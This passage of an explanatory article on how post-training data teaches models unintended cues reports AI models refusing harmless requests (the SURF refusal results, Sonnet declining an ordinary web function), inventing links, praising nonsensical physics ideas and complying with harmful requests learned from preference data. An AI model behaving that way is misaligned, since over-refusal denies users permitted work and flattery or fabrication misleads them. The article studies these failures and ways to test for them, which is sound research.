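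The company can do the same by giving billing complaints ticket numbers typical of tickets assigned to the Network team. If the tuned model still consistently answers "Billing", it has not learned to rely on the number, even though the number alone predicts the team for 72% of tickets.

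## Failures in released models traced to their training data

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied: "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Haiku gave the right sum while denying it, so a lack of arithmetic can't explain the error. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, tried many small sums and found that Haiku rejected most of them. They then reworded one sum and asked each version 20 times. These are some of the results:

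| Answered "no" (%) | Wordings |
|---|---|
| 100 | "Is 2+5=7?", "Does 2+5 equal 7?", "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" |
| 65 | "Is two+5=7?" |
| 0 | "Is it true that 2+5=7?", "Is (2+5)=7?", "Is two+five=seven?" |

Haiku also answered "no" every time to "Is 2+5≠7?", where "no" is correct. So its answer changed when only the wording did, but not when the meaning was reversed. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in which wordings triggered the denial.

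They suspect the cause is how developers assemble training data. The data come in separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting false claims. If a certain form of question appears mostly in the chunk about false claims, that form becomes a surface cue that predicts a denial. Every response in the chunk can be correct, so checking the examples one at a time would not reveal the problem. Anthropic has not published Haiku's training data, so outsiders can't check this explanation for the sums.

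### A search for failures

Murray and colleagues built a program called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to find unintended model behaviour. It only needs to send prompts to a model and read the replies. A developer gives it a rubric describing the failure to look for, such as telling users they are wrong when they are right.

SURF builds its prompts from attributes, which are short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian". A language model extracted these from the prompts in the SFT data of Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The search then works in rounds:

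1. SURF draws up to five attributes at a time, and a language model writes a prompt that fits them all. A round typically produces 360 prompts.
2. The model under test answers each prompt.
3. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. Scores above 70 are meant for clear failures.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far and gives more weight to their attributes in the next round.

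The weight of an attribute a is

$$w(a) = \sum_{j \in B} s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

B is the set of saved prompts, s_j is the score of prompt j, and A_j is the set of attributes used to write it. Suppose three saved prompts score 90, 80 and 30. If the first two ask about an invention and only the third is in Russian, "asks about an invention" gets a weight of 170 and "is in Russian" gets 30. The next round will draw the first attribute nearly six times as often.

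A search is set to run for about 20 rounds, though scores usually level off after 5 to 15. Because each search tends to settle on one kind of prompt, Murray and colleagues usually ran 15 searches in parallel.

### What the search found

They looked for five behaviours that are useful in some contexts but were wrong for the prompt: writing code, analysing a problem while ignoring the user's distress, using mathematics, contradicting the user, and refusing. The table shows what percentage of each search's 75 final prompts produced the failure.

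| Model | Refusal | Analysis | Contradiction | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 12 | 52 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 91 | 39 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 39 | 9 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 63 | 23 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 88 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 60 | 13 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 100 | 85 | 47 | 13 |

SURF selects prompts because they cause failures, so these percentages do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The 100% for Sonnet 4.5 means that SURF ended with 75 harmless requests that Sonnet refused. A search could find 75 such requests even if Sonnet refused only one harmless request in a million.

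Comparisons between models are also weak evidence. A low figure may mean that a model has few failures of that kind or that the search missed them, and Murray and colleagues allow for both explanations of the low mathematics scores. The attributes came from Tülu 3's own training prompts, which may have made its failures easier to find. Opus 4.5 also served as a judge and could have been lenient towards its own answers.

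Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary web function, apparently because the function's name and description included financial words such as "voucher" and "invoice". GPT-5.1 turned a list of things to do in different weather ("If it's sunny, go for a walk") into Python code. When a user told Opus 4.5 about accidentally locking their son in his room, Opus treated the message as a riddle whose answer was a donkey.

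To check that these failures weren't one-offs, Murray and colleagues reworded each of the top 45 prompts from a search 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version. Average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than for the original prompts. The failures therefore extend to similar prompts, but the test didn't measure how often people send them.

The main searches also used models without a system prompt, the instructions that an application places before a conversation. When Murray and colleagues added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude, failure rates fell greatly. The prompts' descriptions of how Claude should behave may counteract the cues directly, but the extra text may also help by making the input less like the training examples.

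### Tracing a failure back to the data

A second program, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), looks for training examples that could have caused a failure. It requires access to the training data, so Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, which Ai2 made by tuning Llama 3.1 on published datasets.

To prepare the data, a language model lists ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every response. TURF converts these descriptions into embeddings and sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups with similar meanings. Given a prompt and a faulty response, it then takes four steps:

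1. **Describe the fault.** One judge lists attributes of the response without seeing the rubric. Another judge, who has the rubric, picks the ones most responsible for the failure. When a single judge did both jobs, it tended to give unhelpful descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".
2. **Find similar responses.** For each chosen attribute, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
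3. **Count features of their prompts.** It looks up the prompts that go with those responses and counts how often each group of prompt attributes occurs.
4. **Pick the suspected trigger.** This is the attribute of the failing prompt whose group has the highest count.

For example, a user asks a model to explain mergesort in ten words or less and without code, and the model writes code anyway. Of the 1,000 matches, 847 mention a programming concept, 312 mention Python, and 3 are in Korean. The suspected trigger is therefore the mention of a programming concept.

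The count does not account for how common an attribute is in the full dataset. If 80% of training prompts were polite, about 800 of any 1,000 matches would probably be polite too, and politeness could look like the trigger for almost anything. A developer should compare each count with the attribute's overall frequency, just as a partial-input test compares accuracy with the majority-class rate.

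### Cues in Tülu 3's data

Murray and colleagues found several habits in Tülu 3 that match patterns in its SFT data, some with TURF and some by searching for keywords:

| Prompt | Tülu 3's response | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Uses elaborate words such as "elucidate" | Writes code that nobody requested | "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset |
| Asks who made another company's AI model | Sometimes names Ai2 | 220 prompts, out of about 940,000, teach Tülu 3 who made it |
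| Asks about the iPhone 13 | Refuses | Several examples refuse to give technical details of this phone |
| Asks a short, simple question | Sometimes writes a story | Many simple questions have fiction as the response |
| Gives a two-part mathematics problem | Ends with "I hope it is correct" | 93% of such problems have this ending |

The stories come from plainly bad examples, such as a question about encouraging a child to read that is answered with a story called "Alex's Literary Adventure". Most of the other examples are reasonable on their own. A request for code can use the word "elucidate", for example, as long as enough other requests use it too.

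In two further cases, Murray and colleagues changed the prompts and measured the effect. The first involves LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. One mathematics dataset makes up 6.8% of Tülu 3's SFT data. LaTeX appears in 23% of that dataset's prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets, and 65% of its responses use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so its responses sometimes include made-up output after the code.

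Adding LaTeX to mathematics questions without changing their meaning increased Tülu 3's use of sympy by 50%. Accuracy fell because the outputs the model invented for its sympy code were often wrong. The model still did this after a later stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewarded correct answers.

The second case involves data-extraction tasks, whose prompts have headings such as "Context:" and ask for short responses such as "YES". Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions into this layout without asking for a short response. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often only one word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The layout led the model to answer problems that need written reasoning with the short responses it had learned for extraction.

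The new layout might have made the questions harder for any model, so Murray and colleagues also tested Qwen2-7B, which had different training data. Its accuracy and response length hardly changed. This supports their explanation, but Llama 3.1 before tuning would have been a better comparison, since Qwen2 differs from Tülu 3 in more than its tuning data.

Both experiments provide good evidence that the format changes Tülu 3's behaviour, but they do not prove that a particular dataset is responsible, because they changed only the prompts. Proving that would require changing the training data and tuning the model again.

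### Rejecting true facts

Murray and colleagues traced a habit of Tülu 3, similar to Haiku's, to its training data. The data include about 11,000 prompts that train the model to challenge users when appropriate. About 250 of them are questions about inventions in one form, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the response correctly says that he did not. After training, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when a question had this form.

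Because the premise was false in all of these examples, a model could fit them equally well by checking who invented what or by rejecting every question of this form. Examples with a fixed request have the same ambiguity.

The researchers varied how many training examples rejected a false premise and how many gave an ordinary answer to a question with a true premise. Both removing rejections and adding questions with true premises made the models deny fewer true facts. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90% of false premises.

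The 250 examples were only part of the cause. Leaving out the full set of 11,000 prompts made models deny true facts less often overall, even though most of those prompts differ in form from the 250. An audit for a single responsible pattern could miss such contributions.

A second experiment, on the phrase "I hope it is correct", gave a similar result. When the researchers removed the phrase from all the SFT data, the model never used it, so the behavior did not come from pretraining. When only some of the two-part problems included the phrase, the model sometimes used it.

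These are the study's strongest results, but they cover only SFT. Released models are trained further, so Murray and colleagues compared Tülu 3's published checkpoints to see how later training affects learned cues. Preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some cues and weakened others, in no pattern the researchers could predict, but generally did not remove them. Larger versions of Tülu 3, with up to 405 billion parameters, also relied on the cues tested, though the smallest version did so most consistently.

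All the tests used a single prompt and response, so they may overstate the problem for longer conversations. When Murray and colleagues put earlier exchanges before the question about an invention, Tülu 3 denied fewer true facts, even when those exchanges were themselves rejections. But long conversations may have cues of their own that these tests could not find.

### When removing the examples does not help

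Rosser and Lee got a much less encouraging result with OLMo 3, another open model from Ai2. They started from the 7-billion-parameter checkpoint that precedes SFT and tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the published data. They used SURF and other methods to choose seven behaviours to study, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

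They then scored every training example for its likely contribution to each behaviour, using methods that included a language-model judge, classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, and gradient-based estimates. They removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, tuned the model again, and compared it with one tuned after removing the same number of examples at random.

Targeted removal clearly worked better than random removal only for reducing refusal. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use such wording less often. Removing the bold markers from the training responses did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. Tuning on coding problems alone also brought out every behaviour except refusal, though some were weaker.

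The scoring methods worked in a test with a known cause. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and 18.7% of the tuned model's answers were misaligned. Removing the 6,000 examples that the judge scored highest lowered the misaligned share to zero, while random removal lowered it to 13.9%.

Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that OLMo 3 had already learned most of these behaviours before SFT. The last part of its pretraining contained a lot of instruction-style text, including Tülu 3's data. SFT may then just make the model act as an assistant more consistently, which brings all the associated habits with it. They also consider whether each behaviour comes from small contributions spread across the whole dataset.

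Their tuned model was a rough substitute for the released one. They trained only a small set of added weights, and the model gave a usable answer as an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released model. Small effects of filtering could be hard to detect in such a model.

The two studies can both be right because they examined different kinds of behaviour. Rejecting true facts about inventions depends on a narrow question format that few other training examples share. Bold text and balanced answers are common across tasks and datasets. For general habits like these, finding training examples that match the behaviour is weak evidence that those examples caused it. A developer needs to retrain the model to find out.

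### Reports from developers

Anthropic and OpenAI, which can inspect training data that outsiders cannot, have each described a failure in a 2026 model. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or other languages. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), using a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. Because the tool can invent details, they looked for recurring themes and checked them in other ways.

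In five conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model began to write it. One prompt that led to a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some SFT examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they later found such examples.

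Such examples would do harm because the model was trained to predict the response, whose language depended on an original prompt the model never saw. It had to guess that language from traces in the translation, such as the topic or an unusual phrase. Truncated tickets cause a similar problem. The model's behaviour closely matches what these examples would teach, although only retraining without them could confirm the cause.

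In the other case, the problem began outside SFT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. A later analysis found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions.

During reinforcement learning, a reward for sounding nerdy favoured the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it scored answers containing either word higher than other answers to the same problem. The reward applied only with the Nerdy instructions, but the use of these words spread to answers without them. OpenAI also found many examples with these words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and explains that developers can reuse a model's answers from reinforcement learning as SFT data.

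A tool like TURF could have found the examples mentioning goblins in the SFT data, but not the reward that produced them. If developers had filtered out those examples but kept the reward, the habit would probably have returned.

Preference data can also teach unintended behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced OLMo 2 7B's growing willingness to comply with certain harmful requests to examples used in DPO. Filtering out those examples before retraining significantly reduced the behaviour. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which promotes the company's own software, describes how models learned from the preference data for OLMo and Tülu 3 to invent web links on sensitive topics and to praise nonsensical ideas about physics. Changes to the data or the training only partly reversed these behaviours.

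### Sentence patterns as cues

The cues in Tülu 3 are mostly words and layouts, but grammar might be a cue too. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. They test whether models associate these templates with particular topics, and give the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?".

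In a controlled experiment, OLMo 2 models were tuned on facts from Wikipedia, with a different sentence pattern for each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of facts correctly with the usual pattern, but 40% with a pattern from another type. Replacing key words with their opposites lowered accuracy only to 93%, but using random words in the same grammatical pattern lowered it to 13%, so the nonsense question about Paris is not typical of the results.

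The drop with unfamiliar patterns is also less surprising than it looks, because the sentences indicated only that two things were related. Apart from the subject, the pattern was the model's only clue to which type of fact to give.

Shaib and colleagues tested the released OLMo-2-7B on FLAN templates from its own tuning data. The model had to classify the sentiment of tweets, with some template words replaced by synonyms. They classed a template as familiar for an example if the model had answered correctly with the template's original wording. Accuracy was 85% with familiar templates and 48% with the others. Some of this gap would appear even if the model had learned no link between grammar and subject, because a template that worked before a small change in wording is likely to work after it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 36% in the same test, but Shaib and colleagues call that result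 speculative because they don't know whether GPT-4o was trained on FLAN.

### Irrelevant details in the prompt

Tuning may also make models more likely to use details that should not affect the answer. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, gave GPT-4o the text "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". They call this semantic leakage. Semantic leakage differs from label leakage because "yellow" does not reveal a correct answer.

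They wrote 109 prompts of this kind and paired each with a control, such as "He works as a", that lacked the irrelevant detail. For each pair, a program measured which of the model's two continuations was closer in meaning to the detail. The leak rate is the percentage of pairs in which the continuation of the full prompt was closer, with ties counting as half. A model that ignores the detail should score about 50%.

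All 13 models scored well above 50%. For the Llama models, Gonen and colleagues could compare versions before and after tuning:

| Model | Base model (%) | Tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8 | 72.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6 | 76.3 |

The tuned version leaked more in every pair, and results on two other similarity measures were in the same direction. The difference for Llama 2 13B was not statistically significant.

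Gonen and colleagues did not trace the increase in leakage after instruction tuning to particular data. One possible cause is that nearly every detail of the prompts in an instruction dataset matters to the response, so a model is rarely trained to ignore one. Another is that tuning often makes a model's output less varied. Leakage in the Llama models was generally higher at low temperature settings, which also reduce variety.

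It is also unclear how much of this behaviour is a mistake. People usually mention things for a reason, so someone asked to complete "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" might assume the koalas matter and write "eucalyptus leaves" as a joke. Human completions of the same 109 prompts would give a fairer baseline than 50%.

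## Rewording the instruction to test a tuned model

To test a model for template overfitting, the tester keeps the problems and labels fixed, rewords the instruction in several ways without changing its meaning, and scores the model under each wording. If the scores vary widely, the model depends on wording that should not matter.

Instruction sensitivity is the standard deviation of those scores. For a model θ and K wordings, with M_k as the score under wording k and M̄ as the mean score, it is

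$$S(\theta) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(M_k - \bar{M}\right)^2}$$

Suppose the broadband company tries five wordings on the same tickets and gets accuracies of 85%, 84%, 82%, 80% and 79%. The mean is 82%, and the squared differences from it are 9, 4, 0, 4 and 9, which add up to 26. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a sensitivity of about 2.5 points.

A low value can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose the model routes ticket A correctly and ticket B wrongly under one wording, and does the reverse under another. Accuracy is 50% both times, so the sensitivity is zero, although the wording changed both results. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, therefore split the variance of the individual results:

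$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_j[Y_{ij}]\big)}_{V_{\text{question}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\text{Var}_j(Y_{ij})\big]}_{V_{\text{wording}}}$$

Y is 1 if the model gets question i right under wording j, and 0 otherwise. V_question is large when some questions are consistently harder than others, and V_wording is large when the model gets the same question right under one wording and wrong under another. In the two-ticket example, V_wording accounts for all the variance.

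### Wordings that the model has not seen

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested whether tuned models do worse on instructions that were not in their tuning data. They had 36 graduate students in language processing write 319 new instructions for more than 80 tasks from MMLU and from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests. They compared these with instructions from each model's own tuning data.

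| Model | Seen wordings (%) | New wordings (%) | Largest loss on one type of task (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | 5.5 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | 3.4 |
| Alpaca 7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | 15.7 |
| Alpaca 13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | 14.0 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 | 11.4 |

All five models did worse with new wordings of the instructions. A later version of *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* reports that the drop in performance was statistically significant for every model except T0++. Larger models were no more robust to the new wordings, at least among Flan-T5 models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

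Some of the loss may come from the content of the new instructions rather than their unfamiliarity. The instructions seen in training covered a general type of question, while the students mostly wrote theirs for one particular task. On MMLU, where the students' instructions were also general, no model lost more than 2.2 points.

Another experiment gives better evidence that familiar wording matters. On seven BIG-bench tasks, Flan-T5 11B scored higher on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct but unfamiliar one. In one task, the model had to name the language of a sentence, but the wrong instruction asked which category four words belong to. The model could probably infer the real task from the sentence and the answer options, so the familiar instruction may have helped mainly by prompting an answer in the right form.

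Sun and colleagues tested only tuned models, so their results do not show whether tuning made the models more or less sensitive to wording.

### Sensitivity before and after tuning

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured the same models before and after tuning. The task was to decide whether a passage answers a search query. Choi tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 10,000 query-passage pairs, using one fixed instruction per run, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

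Training instruction A is just the question of whether the passage answers the query. Instruction B adds a detailed definition of relevance, which rules out passages that only touch on the topic. Choi tested every model with ten other wordings of the request, which GPT-5.5 drafted and Choi screened by hand.

For each test query, the model ranked 100 passages by how much more likely it was to output the label "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". The score is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are at the top of the first ten. The table gives the mean score over the ten wordings, with the instruction sensitivity in brackets.

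| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on A | Tuned on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.375 (0.0905) | 0.524 (0.0265) | 0.502 (0.0299) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.638 (0.0332) | 0.724 (0.0143) | 0.710 (0.0152) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.710 (0.0126) | 0.741 (0.0086) | 0.729 (0.0189) |

Tuning on a fixed instruction cut sensitivity to wording by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. Before tuning, Qwen3-1.7B scored from 0.200 to 0.475 depending on the wording. After tuning on instruction A, it scored from 0.480 to 0.555. These scores are far below 1, so a ceiling effect is unlikely to explain the smaller spread.

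In the 8B model, sensitivity fell by 31% after tuning on A and rose by 50% after tuning on B. Neither change was reliable on its own, since both 95% confidence intervals included zero. But the difference between the two tuned models was reliable, at 0.0103 with an interval from 0.0021 to 0.0173. This is possible because both changes start from the same untuned model, whose sensitivity is itself uncertain, and that uncertainty cancels out:

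$$(S_B - S_{\text{before}}) - (S_A - S_{\text{before}}) = S_B - S_A$$

A third training instruction, C, with intermediate detail, differed from A by almost the same amount as B did (0.0106). The three instructions differ in both length and detail, so the experiment can't show which matters. There is only weak evidence that the model tuned on B came to depend on the long definition. It scored lowest on the very short question "Does the passage answer the query?", averaging 0.690, compared with 0.702 before tuning, but that score varied by about 0.02 between seeds.

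Choi also tried A and B on two other models. Like Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B was less sensitive after tuning on A (0.0059) than on B (0.0083). This held for all three seeds, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Mistral-7B was more sensitive after A (0.0165) than after B (0.0155), compared with 0.0174 before tuning.

All of these models had already been through general instruction tuning, so the results apply to further tuning on one narrow task. In that setting, tuning with a fixed instruction often makes a model less sensitive to rewording, and it did not make a model reliably more sensitive in any of the cases tested.

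### How a model can pass while ignoring the instruction

The apparent conflict with the Sokoban experiment, where tuning on a fixed prompt cut success on renamed moves to zero, arises because the two tests measure different things. Renaming a move changes the right answer, for example from "up" to "1", while a paraphrase leaves it the same because the instruction still means the same thing.

A model that ignores its instruction therefore has a sensitivity of zero, but it fails once the moves have new names. Most of the models that Lin and colleagues trained on fixed prompts failed this way in the fake environment.

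Sensitivity to wording may fall after tuning because the model has learned to recognise the request in many forms, or because it has learned to do the trained task regardless of the prompt. Choi's ten wordings cannot distinguish these explanations, because they are all instructions to make the same judgement. An instruction to answer "Relevant" only if the passage does *not* answer the query would help to distinguish them.

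Suppose the broadband company's model scores 84% under all five wordings of the usual request, so its sensitivity is zero. The company then asks which team should *not* handle the ticket. A model that ignores the request will be right only on the 16% of tickets it would normally send to the wrong team.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

A model can also look sensitive to rewording when only the form of its answers has changed. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that this accounts for much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They tested seven tuned models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each.

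Evaluators usually score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the options, without letting it write an answer. For open questions, a program typically extracts the model's answer and compares it with the correct one. Hua and colleagues compared these methods with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checked whether each written response matched the correct answer.

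On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also stayed nearly the same across templates, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, up from 0.30 under the usual scoring. A judge model isn't always necessary. On mathematics problems, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave about equally stable results (the next section covers cases where mathematics graders disagree).

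Lim and Lim (2026), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, show how much strict scoring can affect measured accuracy. They gave 20 tuned models MMLU questions with the options labelled in different ways, and accepted only the exact symbol of the right option. Average accuracy was 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. One Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 80.6% with numbers and 8.4% with Roman numerals. Guessing would score 25%, so the model probably gave most of its answers in some other form. That is a failure to follow the instruction, but it is weak evidence of whether the model knew the answers.

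*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) measured the category a model chose separately from the format of its answer. Eight open models sorted 4,000 news articles into four categories and had to return the result as JSON, a structured format that programs can read. With the original prompt, 94.7% of Llama 3 8B's responses contained valid JSON. With one paraphrase, only 14.8% did, although the model usually chose the same category. Qwen2.5 7B's rate fell from 98.6% to 31.2% with the same paraphrase, while Mistral 7B's hardly changed.

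These results support Hua and colleagues' claim that scoring can exaggerate how much a model's decisions change. But the format failures are still a real problem for a company whose software reads the model's output, because the software can't use a correct decision if it can't parse the JSON.

### Free generation and forced choice

The scoring method can matter even when the format is right. In a second experiment, Choi tuned Qwen3-8B to judge whether a product matches a search query, and scored it in two ways. In free generation, the model writes a few tokens and a program checks whether they begin with "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". In forced choice, a program picks the label to which the model assigns the higher probability. The table shows the sensitivity in percentage points.

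| Scoring | Before tuning | Tuned on wording 1 | Tuned on wording 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| Forced choice | 1.36 | 1.19 | 1.38 |

Tuning appears to increase sensitivity to rewording under free generation but not under forced choice. Invalid answers can't explain the difference, because 99.8% of the generated responses began with a valid label. Average accuracy was also nearly the same under both methods.

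But the differences are small, and Choi gives confidence intervals only for the passage task. Unlike in the passage experiment, the ten test wordings included the two used for training. Under free generation, tuning on wording 1 raised accuracy by more than 5 points with that wording but by only about 1 point on average with the other nine, and the spread of the average scores among those nine fell. For the model tuned on wording 10, the spread still rose when wording 10 was left out.

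Hua and colleagues say probability-based scoring exaggerates sensitivity, but in Choi's experiment it was free generation that suggested an increase. One possible reason is that Choi's wordings all ask for the same two labels, so comparing the labels' probabilities makes sense for each wording. Hua and colleagues' templates also changed the form of the answer, so a model may give much of its probability to forms that the scoring does not count.

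### How much sensitivity is left

Better scoring does not remove all of the sensitivity to wording. Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which they present as evidence of stability. But on the other 27%, the template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA, that share was nearly half. Rigid scoring can't be the cause, because people marked these answers. The overall scores stayed stable because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

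Judge models can also be sensitive to their own instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge received two wordings of the same instruction, and received each wording twice, so that the researchers could subtract its disagreement with itself:

$$\Delta = \text{agreement between wordings} - \text{agreement between repeats}$$

Rewording the instruction lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 points when the judge decided whether a statement was true, and by 18.1 points when it rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. This does not overturn Hua and colleagues' result, because they kept the judge's instruction fixed and gave the judge the correct answer, which makes judging easier. But a different judging instruction might have changed their scores somewhat.

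Some of the steadiest judges were recent models. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 1.6 points on true-or-false decisions and 6.2 on coherence, compared with 11.4 and 33.2 for Llama 3 8B. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two problems they would deal with first and found that rewording the prompts caused no statistically reliable shift in their choices.

Romanou and colleagues reworded the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks but did not change the instruction. For each type of change, the table shows the largest drop in accuracy, averaged over the benchmarks.

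| Model | Paraphrased questions (points) | Typos, spacing and similar changes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 6.49 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.66 | 9.32 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.49 | 7.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 7.49 |

Most of these models handled paraphrases well but not typos. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that it may have made the questions easier by putting them into standard language. They also ran each test only once, so some of the effect they attribute to wording could be random variation between runs.

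Models tuned for a narrow purpose can still be extremely sensitive to rewording. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One succeeded in all 50 attempts when told to "fire up the stove", but in only 3 of 50 when told to "turn on the stove". Success depended on what the robot did, so the scoring of text can't explain the gap. This pair is not typical, however, because the paper uses it to illustrate how large the differences can get.

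### Rules for a sound test

1. Collect wordings from several people and models, and leave out any that appear in the training data. Report the score on the training wording separately.
2. Before running the test, check that every wording calls for the same answer. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, the researchers dropped any rewritten prompt that either of two judges rejected, which left 262 of 285. In an earlier version of *JudgeSense*, one template reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated the disagreement for every judge.
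3. Test the model before tuning with the same wordings.
4. Repeat at least one wording unchanged to measure random variation. If the model often disagrees with itself, the test can't measure the effect of wording well. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results where a judge's agreement with itself is below 90%.
5. Score the decision and its format separately, and check a sample of the scores by hand.
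6. Report the mean, the standard deviation, the lowest score and the share of questions whose result changes, with confidence intervals. A small test that finds no effect may simply have missed one. In *JudgeSense*, 36 of the 87 usable results were smaller than the test could reliably detect.
7. Include at least one instruction that calls for a different answer to the same problem.

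## Changing the problem to test a tuned model

The opposite of a rewording test keeps a problem looking similar but changes what solves it, so that a model that applies a memorised method gives a wrong answer. The broadband company could try the ticket "My connection no longer drops every few minutes, but you charged me twice for the engineer." Most of the words suggest a network fault, but the ticket belongs to Billing.

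### Three presenters at a round table

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example. Ten people sit at a round table, and an organiser picks three of them at random to give a presentation. What is the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to pick the three. Each run of three consecutive seats has a different person in the middle, so there are 10 runs, and the probability is 10/120, or 1/12.

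In the altered version, the three people present in a specific order. The question now asks for the probability that the first and second presenters sit next to each other and that the second and third do too. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but the second presenter must also be the one in the middle, which happens a third of the time:

$$\frac{1}{12} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{36}$$

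In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet noted that all three had to sit consecutively, went back to the original count and answered 1/12. It solved the altered problem in 10 of 20 attempts, and about three of the ten failures were of this kind, so the error is occasional even on a problem chosen to illustrate it.

In another example, the original problem asked for all solutions to an equation, while the altered version changed the equation and asked only for the smallest solution. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini found the solutions to the altered equation but listed both, 10 and 13.

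### Building the hard versions

The original problems come from MATH, a set of school competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard version of each of 279 level-5 problems, changing as few words as possible. The simple version can be solved by the original method, usually with different numbers, but that method no longer works on the hard version. Both versions have a different answer from the original, so a memorised answer is always wrong. A second annotator checked each new answer.

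The table gives the accuracy of five of the 18 models tested, in percent.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
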